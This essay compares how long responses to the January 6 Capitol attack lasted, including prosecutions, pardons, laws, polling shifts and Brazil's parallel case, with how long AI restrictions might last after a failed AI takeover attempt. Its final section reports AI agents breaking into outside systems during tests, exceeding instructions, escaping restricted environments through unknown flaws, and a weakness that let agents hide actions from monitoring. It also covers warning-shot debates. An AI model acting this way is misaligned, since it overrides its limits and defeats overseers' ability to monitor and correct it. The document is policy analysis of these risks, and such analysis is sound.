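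Rules made by one company have lasted no better than punishments. After about 18 months, Meta dropped the special penalties it had set for Trump's return. The two surviving rules in the table are both statutes, so they may have lasted more because statutes are hard to repeal than because they are rules. There is no punishment written into a statute to compare them with, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish named people by passing a law.

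### Support from both parties

Support from both parties is a good explanation for the Electoral Count Reform Act and the emergency money for the Capitol's security, but a poor one for other outcomes. The second impeachment drew more votes from the president's own party than any before it, but it imposed no penalty. Several Republican senators objected to the pardons for violent rioters, but this had no effect because a pardon doesn't require a vote in Congress.

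Congress's 2022 law requiring a plaque for the police stayed in force, but according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Reveal Plot to Eternally Shame Trump*, Capitol staff did not put the plaque up until March 2026, three years late. They placed it in a basement hallway on the Senate side.

The cases suggest that a response was most likely to end when one person could end it and that power passed to someone who wanted it gone. This explains why the prison sentences, Twitter's ban and the federal charges against Trump ended, but not why judges dismissed some state cases for lack of evidence.

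### How Republican opinion moved

Shared support also faded among voters. In the week after the attack, nine in ten Americans opposed it and 56 per cent favoured efforts in Congress to bar Trump from office, Langer (2021) reported for ABC News and The Washington Post in *With partial blame for the Capitol attack, majority favors barring Trump*. Several pollsters asked the same questions again in later years, so the change can be measured.

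The Pew Research Center asked in January 2021 and again a year later how much responsibility Trump bore for the attack. The Washington Post and the University of Maryland asked a similar question in December 2021 and December 2023. CBS News has asked throughout whether people approve of the attack, and its *4 years later, Republicans' disapproval of Jan. 6 attack continues to soften* compares the answers.

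| Republicans who said | First poll | Later poll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump bore no responsibility (Pew) | 46% (January 2021) | 57% (January 2022) | +11 points |
| Trump bore a great deal or good amount of responsibility (Post–Maryland) | 27% (December 2021) | 14% (December 2023) | −13 points |
| They strongly disapproved of the attack (CBS News) | 51% (January 2021) | 30% (January 2025) | −21 points |

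CBS News first noticed the change within months of the attack, and Pew found an 11-point shift in one year, before the House committee had held most of its hearings. Republicans also became less willing to call the attack an insurrection. About half as many told Monmouth University that the term was appropriate in 2023 as in 2021, according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *Half as Many Republicans Call Jan. 6 an ‘Insurrection’ Compared to 2021* (2023). The answers of Democrats and independents hardly changed.

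Republicans came to mind the attack less, or stopped blaming Trump for it, but most did not come to approve of it. Polls like these also interview different people each time, and some Republicans who were angry with Trump in 2021 may since have stopped calling themselves Republicans. That would shift the party's figures even if few people had changed their minds.

Opinion in the country as a whole moved much less. In the Post–Maryland polls, the share of all adults who blamed Trump a great deal or a good amount fell from 60 to 53 per cent. Majorities opposed the pardons when he issued them. The shift inside his party mattered more, because it determined who could win its primaries. The Washington Times (2026) reported that only two of the ten House Republicans who had voted to impeach Trump, David Valadao and Dan Newhouse, were still in Congress by January 2026. Newhouse was about to retire.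 Republican politicians who wanted to keep the penalties in place therefore had good reason not to say so.

### How long laws and orders usually last

Political scientists have studied how long policies last using much larger samples. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, tracked when later Congresses significantly amended the major laws passed in the second half of the twentieth century. Laws that had divided Congress when they passed were more likely to be amended, as were laws passed when the two parties shared control of the government.

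On that evidence, the Electoral Count Reform Act has a fair chance of lasting. Democrats held both chambers and the presidency when it passed, and the bill itself met little opposition, although the spending package that included it was contested. The act has gone four years without an amendment, which is a short time for a major law.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. In *After Enactment* (2010), they found that a programme was more likely to be cut or ended when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from what it was when the programme was created. The fate of these programmes, like that of the January 6 prosecutions, therefore depended partly on later elections.

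Executive orders are easier to undo because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders without anyone else's approval. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower examined orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order when their political views were far from those of the president who issued it.

Pardons are an exception to this pattern. A president can issue one as easily as an executive order, but later presidents cannot revoke it, so they cannot restore the punishments Trump lifted from the rioters.

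Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows major reforms for years after Congress passed them, comes closest to explaining why some measures find defenders. Airline deregulation lasted because the airlines rebuilt their routes and businesses around it, and Congress closed the agency that had set fares. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut rates and removed many tax breaks, but the groups that wanted tax breaks remained, and Congress gradually gave many of them new ones. Patashnik concluded that a reform survives if it changes who has a stake in the policy.

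A 1988 law expanding Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, passed the Senate 86 to 11. Despite that broad support, Congress repealed most of it about 17 months later, after many of the people it was meant to help objected to the new tax that paid for it.

Patashnik's argument closely fits the prosecutions. They created an organised group that wanted them reversed, while the main beneficiaries (the police, Congress and future voters) had no similar organisation. The administration could fire the prosecutors who knew the cases best because they worked for the department that later dropped the cases. The counting law has gained a few stakeholders, such as Arizona, which changed its recount timetable in 2024 to meet the new deadline for certificates.

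### Brazil after January 8, 2023

Brazil had a similar attack on January 8, 2023, when supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost the presidential election the previous October, broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had already been president for a week, and many in the crowd wanted the army to remove him, whereas the crowd at the Capitol had tried to stop the electoral vote count.

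Brazil moved faster against its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. In June 2023, less than six months after the attack, its electoral court barred him from office until 2030, though for attacking the voting system at a 2022 meeting with foreign ambassadors. On September 11, 2025, a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He began serving the sentence that November.

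| Step | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| First conviction of an attacker at trial | 14 months after the attack | 8 months |
| Leader barred from office | Never | 6 months |
| Leader charged | 31 months | 25 months |
| Leader convicted | Never | 32 months |

Brazil took about as long to convict Bolsonaro as the United States took to indict Trump. Its Supreme Court tried the cases itself, so the trial did not have to wait for lower courts to rule on immunity or for appeals to a higher court.

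Critics object mainly to this same arrangement. Judge Alexandre de Moraes oversaw the investigation and sat on the panel that convicted Bolsonaro, and prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill Moraes. Luiz Fux, the dissenting judge, thought the court had no jurisdiction. Some ordinary rioters also received severe sentences. A hairdresser who wrote on a statue in lipstick was sentenced to 14 years, and supporters of an amnesty cited her case.

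In December 2025 Brazil's Congress passed a bill to shorten the sentences, by 291 votes to 148 in the lower house and 48 to 25 in the Senate. Its sponsor said Bolsonaro would spend a little over two years in closed prison instead of about seven. Lula vetoed it on the third anniversary of the Brasília attack. The veto alone gave the sentences little protection, because the bill had passed with more than the 257 deputies and 41 senators needed to override it.

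In Brazil the push to reduce the punishments came from Congress while the man the rioters had opposed was still president. This suggests that reversal doesn't have to wait for the attackers' side to win the presidency. Brazil's president can issue pardons too, but the Supreme Court can strike them down, a power that goes further than any American court claims. In 2023 the Brazilian court annulled a pardon that Bolsonaro had given to Daniel Silveira, a congressman it had convicted of threatening its judges.

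The early ban from office may be the more durable part of Brazil's response. It kept Bolsonaro out of the 2026 presidential race whatever happened to his prison sentence. The United States had no such ban, because the Senate acquitted Trump and the Supreme Court would not let the states impose one.

### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and they take control on January 3, 2027. The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* reported later in November that they had 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for any party since the 1992 election, with four races undecided. ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate* (2026) projected 53 Democratic senators the morning after the vote, with four seats still open. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican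 who introduced the counting law, lost her seat.

The Irish Times attributed the result to rising prices after Trump's war with Iran, so it was not a vote about January 6. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*, a Pew report by Shepard, Daniller and Van Green (2026), found that 57 per cent of the 10,247 adults surveyed the week after the election were excited or relieved that Democrats had won. But only 36 per cent wanted Democratic leaders to take the lead in solving the country's problems, while 15 per cent chose Trump and nearly half wanted both to lead.

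Politico reported on November 27 that Democrats meant to make Trump's last two years in office "a constant reminder of his role" in the unrest, as quoted in Political Wire's *Legacy of January 6 to Follow Trump to the End* (2026). Committees are hiring prosecutors whom the Justice Department fired, including some who worked on the January 6 cases, according to Raw Story's *Dems prepare to rip open old wounds* (2026). The House also plans to mark the anniversary officially for the first time since 2022. Democrats held their own ceremonies outdoors in the years between, according to MacFarlane's *The True History of January 6th Will Be Restored* (2026).

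Other plans concern money and the historical record:

- Joe Morelle, who expects to chair the committee that runs the House's buildings, wants to move the police plaque to a place where tourists can see it.
- Jamie Raskin, the next chair of the Judiciary Committee, plans a bill to support officers who still need treatment for their injuries.
- Other members have proposed a permanent exhibit in the Capitol and an oral history at the Library of Congress.
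- Democrats want to ban payments of public money to the pardoned defendants, and may pass resolutions condemning the pardons.
- They also plan to investigate the abandoned $1.776 billion fund.

Several of these appear in PJ Media's *Congressional Dems to Resurrect J6 Hysteria in MAJOR Way* (2026), a hostile account that quotes MacFarlane's list at length.

Julie Kelly, a writer who has long defended the January 6 defendants, argues in *Resurrection of the Insurrection* that the plan is bad politics, noting that the House committee's hearings did not stop Republicans from winning the House in 2022 or Trump from winning in 2024. She is probably right that more hearings would change few votes, since the polls moved little in Democrats' favour during the first ones. Her objection is weaker against banning payouts or treating injured officers, which would have practical effects even if they changed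 no votes.

### The order on information for Congress

Trump has prepared for the investigations. On November 20 he signed an executive order that requires federal contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their government work. They must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege or risk losing their contracts, Higham (2026) reported in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*. Lawyers cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* said the order could delay congressional investigations because it sets no deadline for officials to review a request.

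The order mainly threatens inquiries into contracts, such as the one for the White House ballroom. It matters less for January 6, because most of the evidence about the pardons and the compensation fund is inside the Justice Department and the White House. Two other steps matter more. The White House counsel has told agencies their staff need approval before testifying, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump signs an executive order to restrict contractor response to Congress*. And the Justice Department issued an opinion on August 10, noted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026), that executive privilege can cover conversations with "private advisers", which Steve Bannon was when he refused to testify.

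The appeals court's ruling against Navarro limits both steps because it held that only the president can decide to claim the privilege. A contractor who withheld papers on an agency's word alone would be taking a risk. Trump's Justice Department probably would not prosecute a witness who refused a subpoena, but Crowell & Moring noted that prosecutors have five years to bring the charge. A witness who defies Congress in 2027 could therefore be charged under the next president. Raskin said the order had the force of an "inter-office memo". Courts had not ruled on it by late November, and the next president could revoke it in a day.

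The fired prosecutors are another source for the committees because they still know the cases. Secrecy rules prevent them from revealing what grand juries heard.

### What Congress can and cannot restore

Some of this needs only a majority in one chamber. The House can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, publish reports, mark the anniversary and condemn the pardons in a resolution. It will also regain control of the select committee's unpublished papers. Zoe Lofgren, a former member of the committee, said in January 2026 that she wanted to reissue its evidence, especially the video (Grayer and Cohen, 2026, *The political divide over January 6 is only deepening*). That would partly replace the Justice Department's deleted database.

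Laws are much harder to pass. Even if Democrats won all four Senate seats that were undecided on the morning after the election, they would have 57, three short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Trump could also veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives, including many Republicans. According to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), little major legislation was likely to become law.

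A ban on payouts has a better chance than most bills because Congress could attach it to a spending bill, as it did in 2022 with the law on counting electoral votes. Trump would then have to block government funding to block the ban. The new Senate majority can also refuse to confirm his nominees. Two Republican senators used that threat to end the compensation fund in August, when their party held the majority and they needed only a few votes.

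Congress cannot restore the punishments, because it cannot cancel a pardon or reinstate the 12 convictions that the courts erased. A new law could not revive most of the abandoned charges, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that a legislature cannot reopen a prosecution after the deadline for bringing charges has passed. Congress could pass a law to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on insurrectionists in office, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that such a law was necessary to apply the ban to federal candidates. The law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

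The damages suits against Trump do not depend on Congress. The appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in January on whether he is immune, and a trial could take place in mid-2028, according to Al Bayan's summary of the Politico report. It would be the first time a jury heard the evidence against him, and it would fall in the middle of the next presidential campaign.

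## Whether restrictions after a failed AI takeover attempt would last

Nobody has reported an AI system trying to take control of a government or of the company that built it, so any estimate of how long restrictions would last after such an attempt has to rely on other evidence. Governments and companies have restricted AI before, regulators have halted other technologies after accidents, and researchers have argued for years about whether a frightening AI incident would change policy at all. Most restrictions on AI have so far been brief. Laws have lasted longer than other restrictions, but they also require less.

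### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Later that month Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

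OpenAI's agents also exceeded their instructions on US government websites that summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Some found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

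These agents gained access without permission, which would be one part of a takeover attempt. But METR concluded that the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, and no company has reported agents seeking lasting control over people. A real attempt would presumably alarm people more, so it would probably draw a stronger response than these incidents did.

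### An executive order and a pledge

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023. It required companies training the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it after 448 days, on January 20, 2025, the day he pardoned the rioters. The Commerce Department's institute for testing models survived, but the administration removed "safety" from its name.

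Anthropic's pledge lasted about twice as long. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It dropped that promise in the version of its policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, which no longer required a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No incident caused the change, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

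Anthropic continued to hold models back after it ended its advance commitment to do so, and it now decides case by case. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical personal newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

### What has resumed since the pauses of 2026

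OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it confirmed that it had suspended part of its latest models' training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources towards safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Six days later the company began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

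The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon reported. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded, using previously unknown flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

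OpenAI announced on October 23, three weeks after the event, that it was restarting frontier AI training. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

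Anthropic said that it, too, had halted outside hacking tests over the summer and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In November Amodei announced another delay, which no incident had prompted. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, "by at least six weeks", to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue.

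Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also told investors on October 26 that it was delaying a model by more than a month, five weeks before it publicly presented the delay as a safety measure. The objection is fair, but outside evaluators have begun working with Anthropic, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and they could in principle confirm the dates.

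A company can also give up a restriction in a contract negotiation. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor on November 12, because it was not confident that the tool's new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, would respect its terms. The cut-off never took effect, and on December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement with stronger protections, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

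### The laws

The European Union's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on a few uses of AI began in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began that August. The heaviest duties, which would have cost companies the most, cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but these cost most companies little.

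California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. It does not let officials stop a training run. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. New York passed a similar reporting law that will take effect on January 1, 2027. A narrower Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

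Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Amodei opposes a broad federal override, according to TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Two halted technologies

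A pause in US funding for some virus research lasted longer than any AI pause. On October 17, 2014, after accidents in government laboratories that summer, the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. It ended on December 19, 2017, when the health department introduced a review panel for such proposals.

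The other halt followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator did not ground the aircraft after the first crash, in October 2018. The second came on March 10, 2019, and the regulator grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had. Engineers traced the crashes to a flight-control system that pushed the nose down when a sensor failed. The regulator lifted its order on November 18, 2020, once Boeing had redesigned the software and airlines had agreed to retrain pilots. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, and the company could not end it alone. China did not let the aircraft return to commercial service until January 2023.

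Both halts led to lasting changes. The review panel outlived the funding pause, and the redesigned software is still in the aircraft. Congress also tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in December 2020. But the Justice Department, which had charged Boeing with fraud in 2021, dropped the criminal case in 2025. A judge criticised that decision but thought the law required him to accept it. The judges who dismissed the seditious conspiracy charges in 2026 reasoned similarly.

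| Restriction | Began | Ended | Duration | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 1 year 3 months | The president |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 24, 2026 | 2 years 5 months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Summer 2026 | August 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for one run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September 20, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI |
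| Anthropic's delayed training run | November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 6 weeks planned | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act | August 1, 2024 | In force, main duties postponed | 2 years 4 months | EU governments and Parliament |
| California's AI law | January 1, 2026 | In force | 11 months | The state, or Congress |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | October 17, 2014 | December 19, 2017 | 3 years 2 months | The executive branch |
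| Grounding of the 737 MAX in the US | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 | 1 year 8 months | The aviation regulator |

The figures for laws still in force run to the start of December 2026 and are minimums.

### Would a warning shot change policy?

People who study AI risk call an event a "warning shot" if it harms or frightens people enough to make them act before something worse happens. A failed takeover attempt would be an extreme example. Whether it would lead to restrictions and how long they would last are separate questions, but the arguments about them overlap.

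A 2022 post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, makes the best-known case that restrictions would last. It compares an AI disaster to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, but the post blames it for regulation that made new American reactors too expensive to build. The US regulator did not approve construction of another until 2012. The post argues that Covid-19 led to much less reform because most people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas a nuclear accident gives them a company and an industry to blame. An AI disaster would also give them a company and an industry to blame, and large technology companies are already unpopular.

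The nuclear example is good evidence that a single accident can help keep a technology restricted for decades. It is weaker evidence about how much the accident itself mattered, because American utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years as costs rose and demand slowed. One commenter on the post added that the restrictions mainly affected civilian power and left military programmes alone. The AI equivalent would be strict rules for the public while the leading laboratories kept working.

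Nate Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, gave the most forceful reply that year. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he said he had advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Covid-19 had killed millions of people, and gain-of-function research has few defenders with a financial stake, yet campaigners had not come close to winning a global ban on it. He saw no reason to expect better with AI, where the economic interests are enormous and the argument for danger is more abstract.

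Commenters answered him with cases in which governments had acted: the security measures after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. The September 11 measures are the best example of durability. Congress created the airport security agency within about ten weeks of the attacks, and it still screens passengers 25 years later. But screening slows passengers only a little and does not stop airlines from selling tickets.

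Soares's own example has also changed, because in May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. So the pandemic did lead to a restriction, but it took five years, and another president can revoke the order without Congress.

A more recent LessWrong post, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), lists eight conditions an event must meet to work as a warning. The event must be likely, happen early enough for people to respond, make a strong impression, and be sudden and surprising. People must be able to tell that AI caused it, it must turn them against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. The post considers several scenarios and concludes that most fail at least one condition. After a pandemic, for example, investigators might never establish that AI had helped to design the pathogen, and governments would probably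 want more AI to fight the next one. Cyberattacks fail partly because people get used to them.

The post leaves rogue AI systems for later research, but its conditions are easy to apply to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The attack was sudden and surprised much of the industry, and nobody disputed that AI had carried it out, because OpenAI admitted it. But it killed nobody and disrupted no service that ordinary people depend on. Condon reported that lawmakers and experts were pressing for a slowdown, while Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". By the end of November, Amodei was still proposing an outline for a federal law. So the attack led to one short pause at OpenAI and much debate, but no new federal statute.

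A failed takeover attempt would probably make a stronger impression, but people might still misunderstand it. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. The first reports would come from one hospital at a time and attribute the deaths to a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have stopped following the story. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, concludes that a warning works only on people who already know what it would mean. This conclusion favors the work her own group does, but January 6 partly supports it, because many Republicans changed their minds about the attack within a year even though Americans had watched it live on television.

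*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that a degraded information environment may make it harder for people to recognize warnings than it once was. Neither side has much direct evidence, and both can cite historical cases. The record supports a narrower claim, that governments act on a frightening event when they can blame an identifiable product and already know what they want to do about it, as they did with the 737 MAX.

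### Pressures to lift a restriction early

Competition would put the most pressure on any long restriction. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 20-month halt, as long as the 737 MAX's, would use up that lead if it applied only to American companies. Amodei rejects any outcome in which authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

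Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, draws a different conclusion from the same gap. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States cannot manage alone, so it should pause soon and try hard to negotiate with China. If he is right about how many years are needed, none of the AI restrictions in the table has lasted nearly long enough, and even the two halts in other fields were too short.

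Financial pressure works in the same direction. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News, and investors will expect new products. They do not seem to have minded a six-week delay, since Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. A six-month delay would test investors' patience much more.

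People would also argue about what had happened. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that a proposal to use AI accidents to win a lasting ban would work, partly because companies that profit from AI could describe an accident as a technical fault they can fix. Sometimes the companies would be right. Investigators of January 6 had thousands of hours of video that the attackers and the police had recorded independently, but most of the evidence after an AI incident would be in the developer's own logs. METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring, so a developer might not know how far an attempt had gone.

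A takeover attempt would be hard to explain even with complete logs. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, points out that developers respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without working out what went wrong inside it. Boeing's regulator could set a clear condition for lifting its order because it knew which system had failed. If nobody knows why an AI system tried to take control, nobody can say when it is safe to resume. A restriction could then last longer because no condition for ending it would ever be met, or end sooner because a company could declare the problem solved and nobody could show otherwise. OpenAI's September pause ended when the company was satisfied, which suggests that a restriction is more likely to end early when the developer makes the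 decision.

### Pressures to keep it

New incidents can renew a restriction that would otherwise fade. The regulator grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash. OpenAI paused again less than a month after its largest run had resumed, and Condon reported that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The Capitol attack was a rare event, and the memory of it faded, but AI systems run constantly and in large numbers, so reminders may keep coming. Repeated incidents could also make such events seem normal, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns about cyberattacks.

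Legal liability gives companies a reason to be cautious after public attention has moved on. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. A developer whose system attempted a takeover could face lawsuits from everyone the system harmed. Companies that sell shares to the public also have to be careful what they promise investors, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors cannot sue a company for ending a pause it never promised to continue.

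The rioters had supporters who wanted them freed and an ally who regained the presidency. An AI system that failed to take control would have neither, so its developer could shut it down or retrain it without anyone campaigning for its release. But if AI companies were restricted, their employees, customers and shareholders would want those restrictions lifted, and the companies are better organised and much richer than the rioters were.

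Some of the companies say they want legal limits. Amodei said that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", according to UA.News. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could exceed people. A law that binds every competitor puts each company at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone. Firms that kept their donation pledges after January 6 faced the disadvantage of acting alone when their rivals resumed giving. The companies would presumably still disagree about what the law should contain, and some may support rules mainly because smaller competitors would struggle to comply.

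Sterri and Skjelbred look outside the industry for supporters of a ban. They think workers whose jobs AI threatens could form a large international movement, because mass job losses are harder to dismiss than an accident. They admit that the strategy has a serious drawback, since it may require letting rapid automation hurt many people first, and the resulting unrest could itself be dangerous. Their idea does address a weakness in the January 6 prosecutions, whose beneficiaries never organised to defend them. Workers would have a continuing financial reason to defend a ban.

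### The January 6 explanations applied to AI

The first explanation, the number of people who must agree to end a measure, fits the AI record well. Trump revoked Biden's order alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic ended their own pauses and pledge. The laws that need a legislature's agreement to repeal have all survived. But needing many people's consent protects a measure only if some of them still want it. In Europe, the Commission, a majority of governments and the Parliament all had to agree to postpone the high-risk duties, and they did so before most of those duties had begun. This has not happened to the American electoral count law.

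Elections explain the end of the executive order but nothing else on the list. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic began and ended under the same president, and Anthropic dropped its pledge more than a year after the 2024 vote. An election could matter more after a takeover attempt if Congress had left the rules to a federal agency, because a new president can replace the officials who enforce them without changing the statute.

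New rules lasted better than punishments after January 6, partly because few people had a reason to resent the rules. AI restrictions would not have this advantage. The electoral count law burdens nobody between elections and has been applied on one day so far. A limit on training AI models would cost companies money every day, and they would keep asking for relief. In this respect, an AI restriction is more like a prison sentence than the electoral count law, because it constantly affects the people under it.

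Support from both parties is the most encouraging of the four. The 99 to 1 vote in the Senate suggests that neither party wants to be seen stopping states from regulating AI. But senators had several reasons for that vote, including children's safety and states' rights, and it is weak evidence of how they would vote on a halt to frontier training. Politicians can agree that something should happen and then disagree about any particular measure, as they did with the January 6 commission.

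### Where the comparison is weak

January 6 is one event in one country. Foreign governments would have a large stake in American restrictions on AI, since a Chinese developer would gain from an American halt to AI development. They had no stake in how long the January 6 rioters stayed in prison, and neither Russia nor China gained anything from the Electoral Count Reform Act.

A restriction on AI would also have to hold continuously, because a short gap could do as much harm as permanent repeal. If a developer trains a dangerous model during the gap, the model still exists when restrictions resume, and if the developer has published it, copies may be running anywhere. Trump's pardons cannot be reversed, but they did not make another attack on the electoral count technically easier, and the law governing the count needs to hold only every fourth January.

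Most of the January 6 rioters went home and did not try again, but an AI system that failed in a takeover attempt could still exist in several copies, or its developer could build a similar one within months using the same method.

Finally, the table compares responses to quite different levels of alarm. Anthropic's pledge and California's law followed no disaster, the gain-of-function pause followed accidents that killed nobody, and the grounding followed 346 deaths. A takeover attempt that killed many people might produce restrictions unlike any in the table, and these cases can't show how long those would last.

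### Which restrictions the evidence favours

Company pledges have been the least durable restrictions. Every pledge that companies alone controlled has ended or been replaced within about two and a half years, and the training pauses lasted days or weeks. The evidence is fairly strong because it matches what happened to the platform bans and donation pledges after January 6, and the reasons are the same. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and it can end the pause without anyone's permission. A pledge can still be useful in the first weeks after an incident, when no legislature can act as quickly.

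Statutes have done better and are the best candidate for a restriction meant to last years, though the evidence is only moderate. The oldest AI law in the table is little more than two years old, and its most expensive duties have not started. California's law has lasted less than a year and does not restrain training. The laws that survive may be the ones that require little, so a statute strict enough to prevent a second attempt could last a much shorter time than these. Its drafters could make it harder to weaken by starting its main duties at once and by giving several independent bodies a say in lifting it, as the 737 MAX's return depended on regulators in many countries.

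Technical safeguards can outlast the pause during which people install them. A pause stops valuable work, so everyone involved wants it to end, but the safeguards are less disruptive to keep. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days with internet access still barred. The 737 MAX kept its new software, and the health department kept its review panel after it dropped the funding ban. These are only three cases, and OpenAI's changes are too recent to judge. A company can also remove a safeguard quietly, and METR and Redwood Research had not checked OpenAI's repairs. Safeguards would probably last longest if a law required them and outsiders inspected them.

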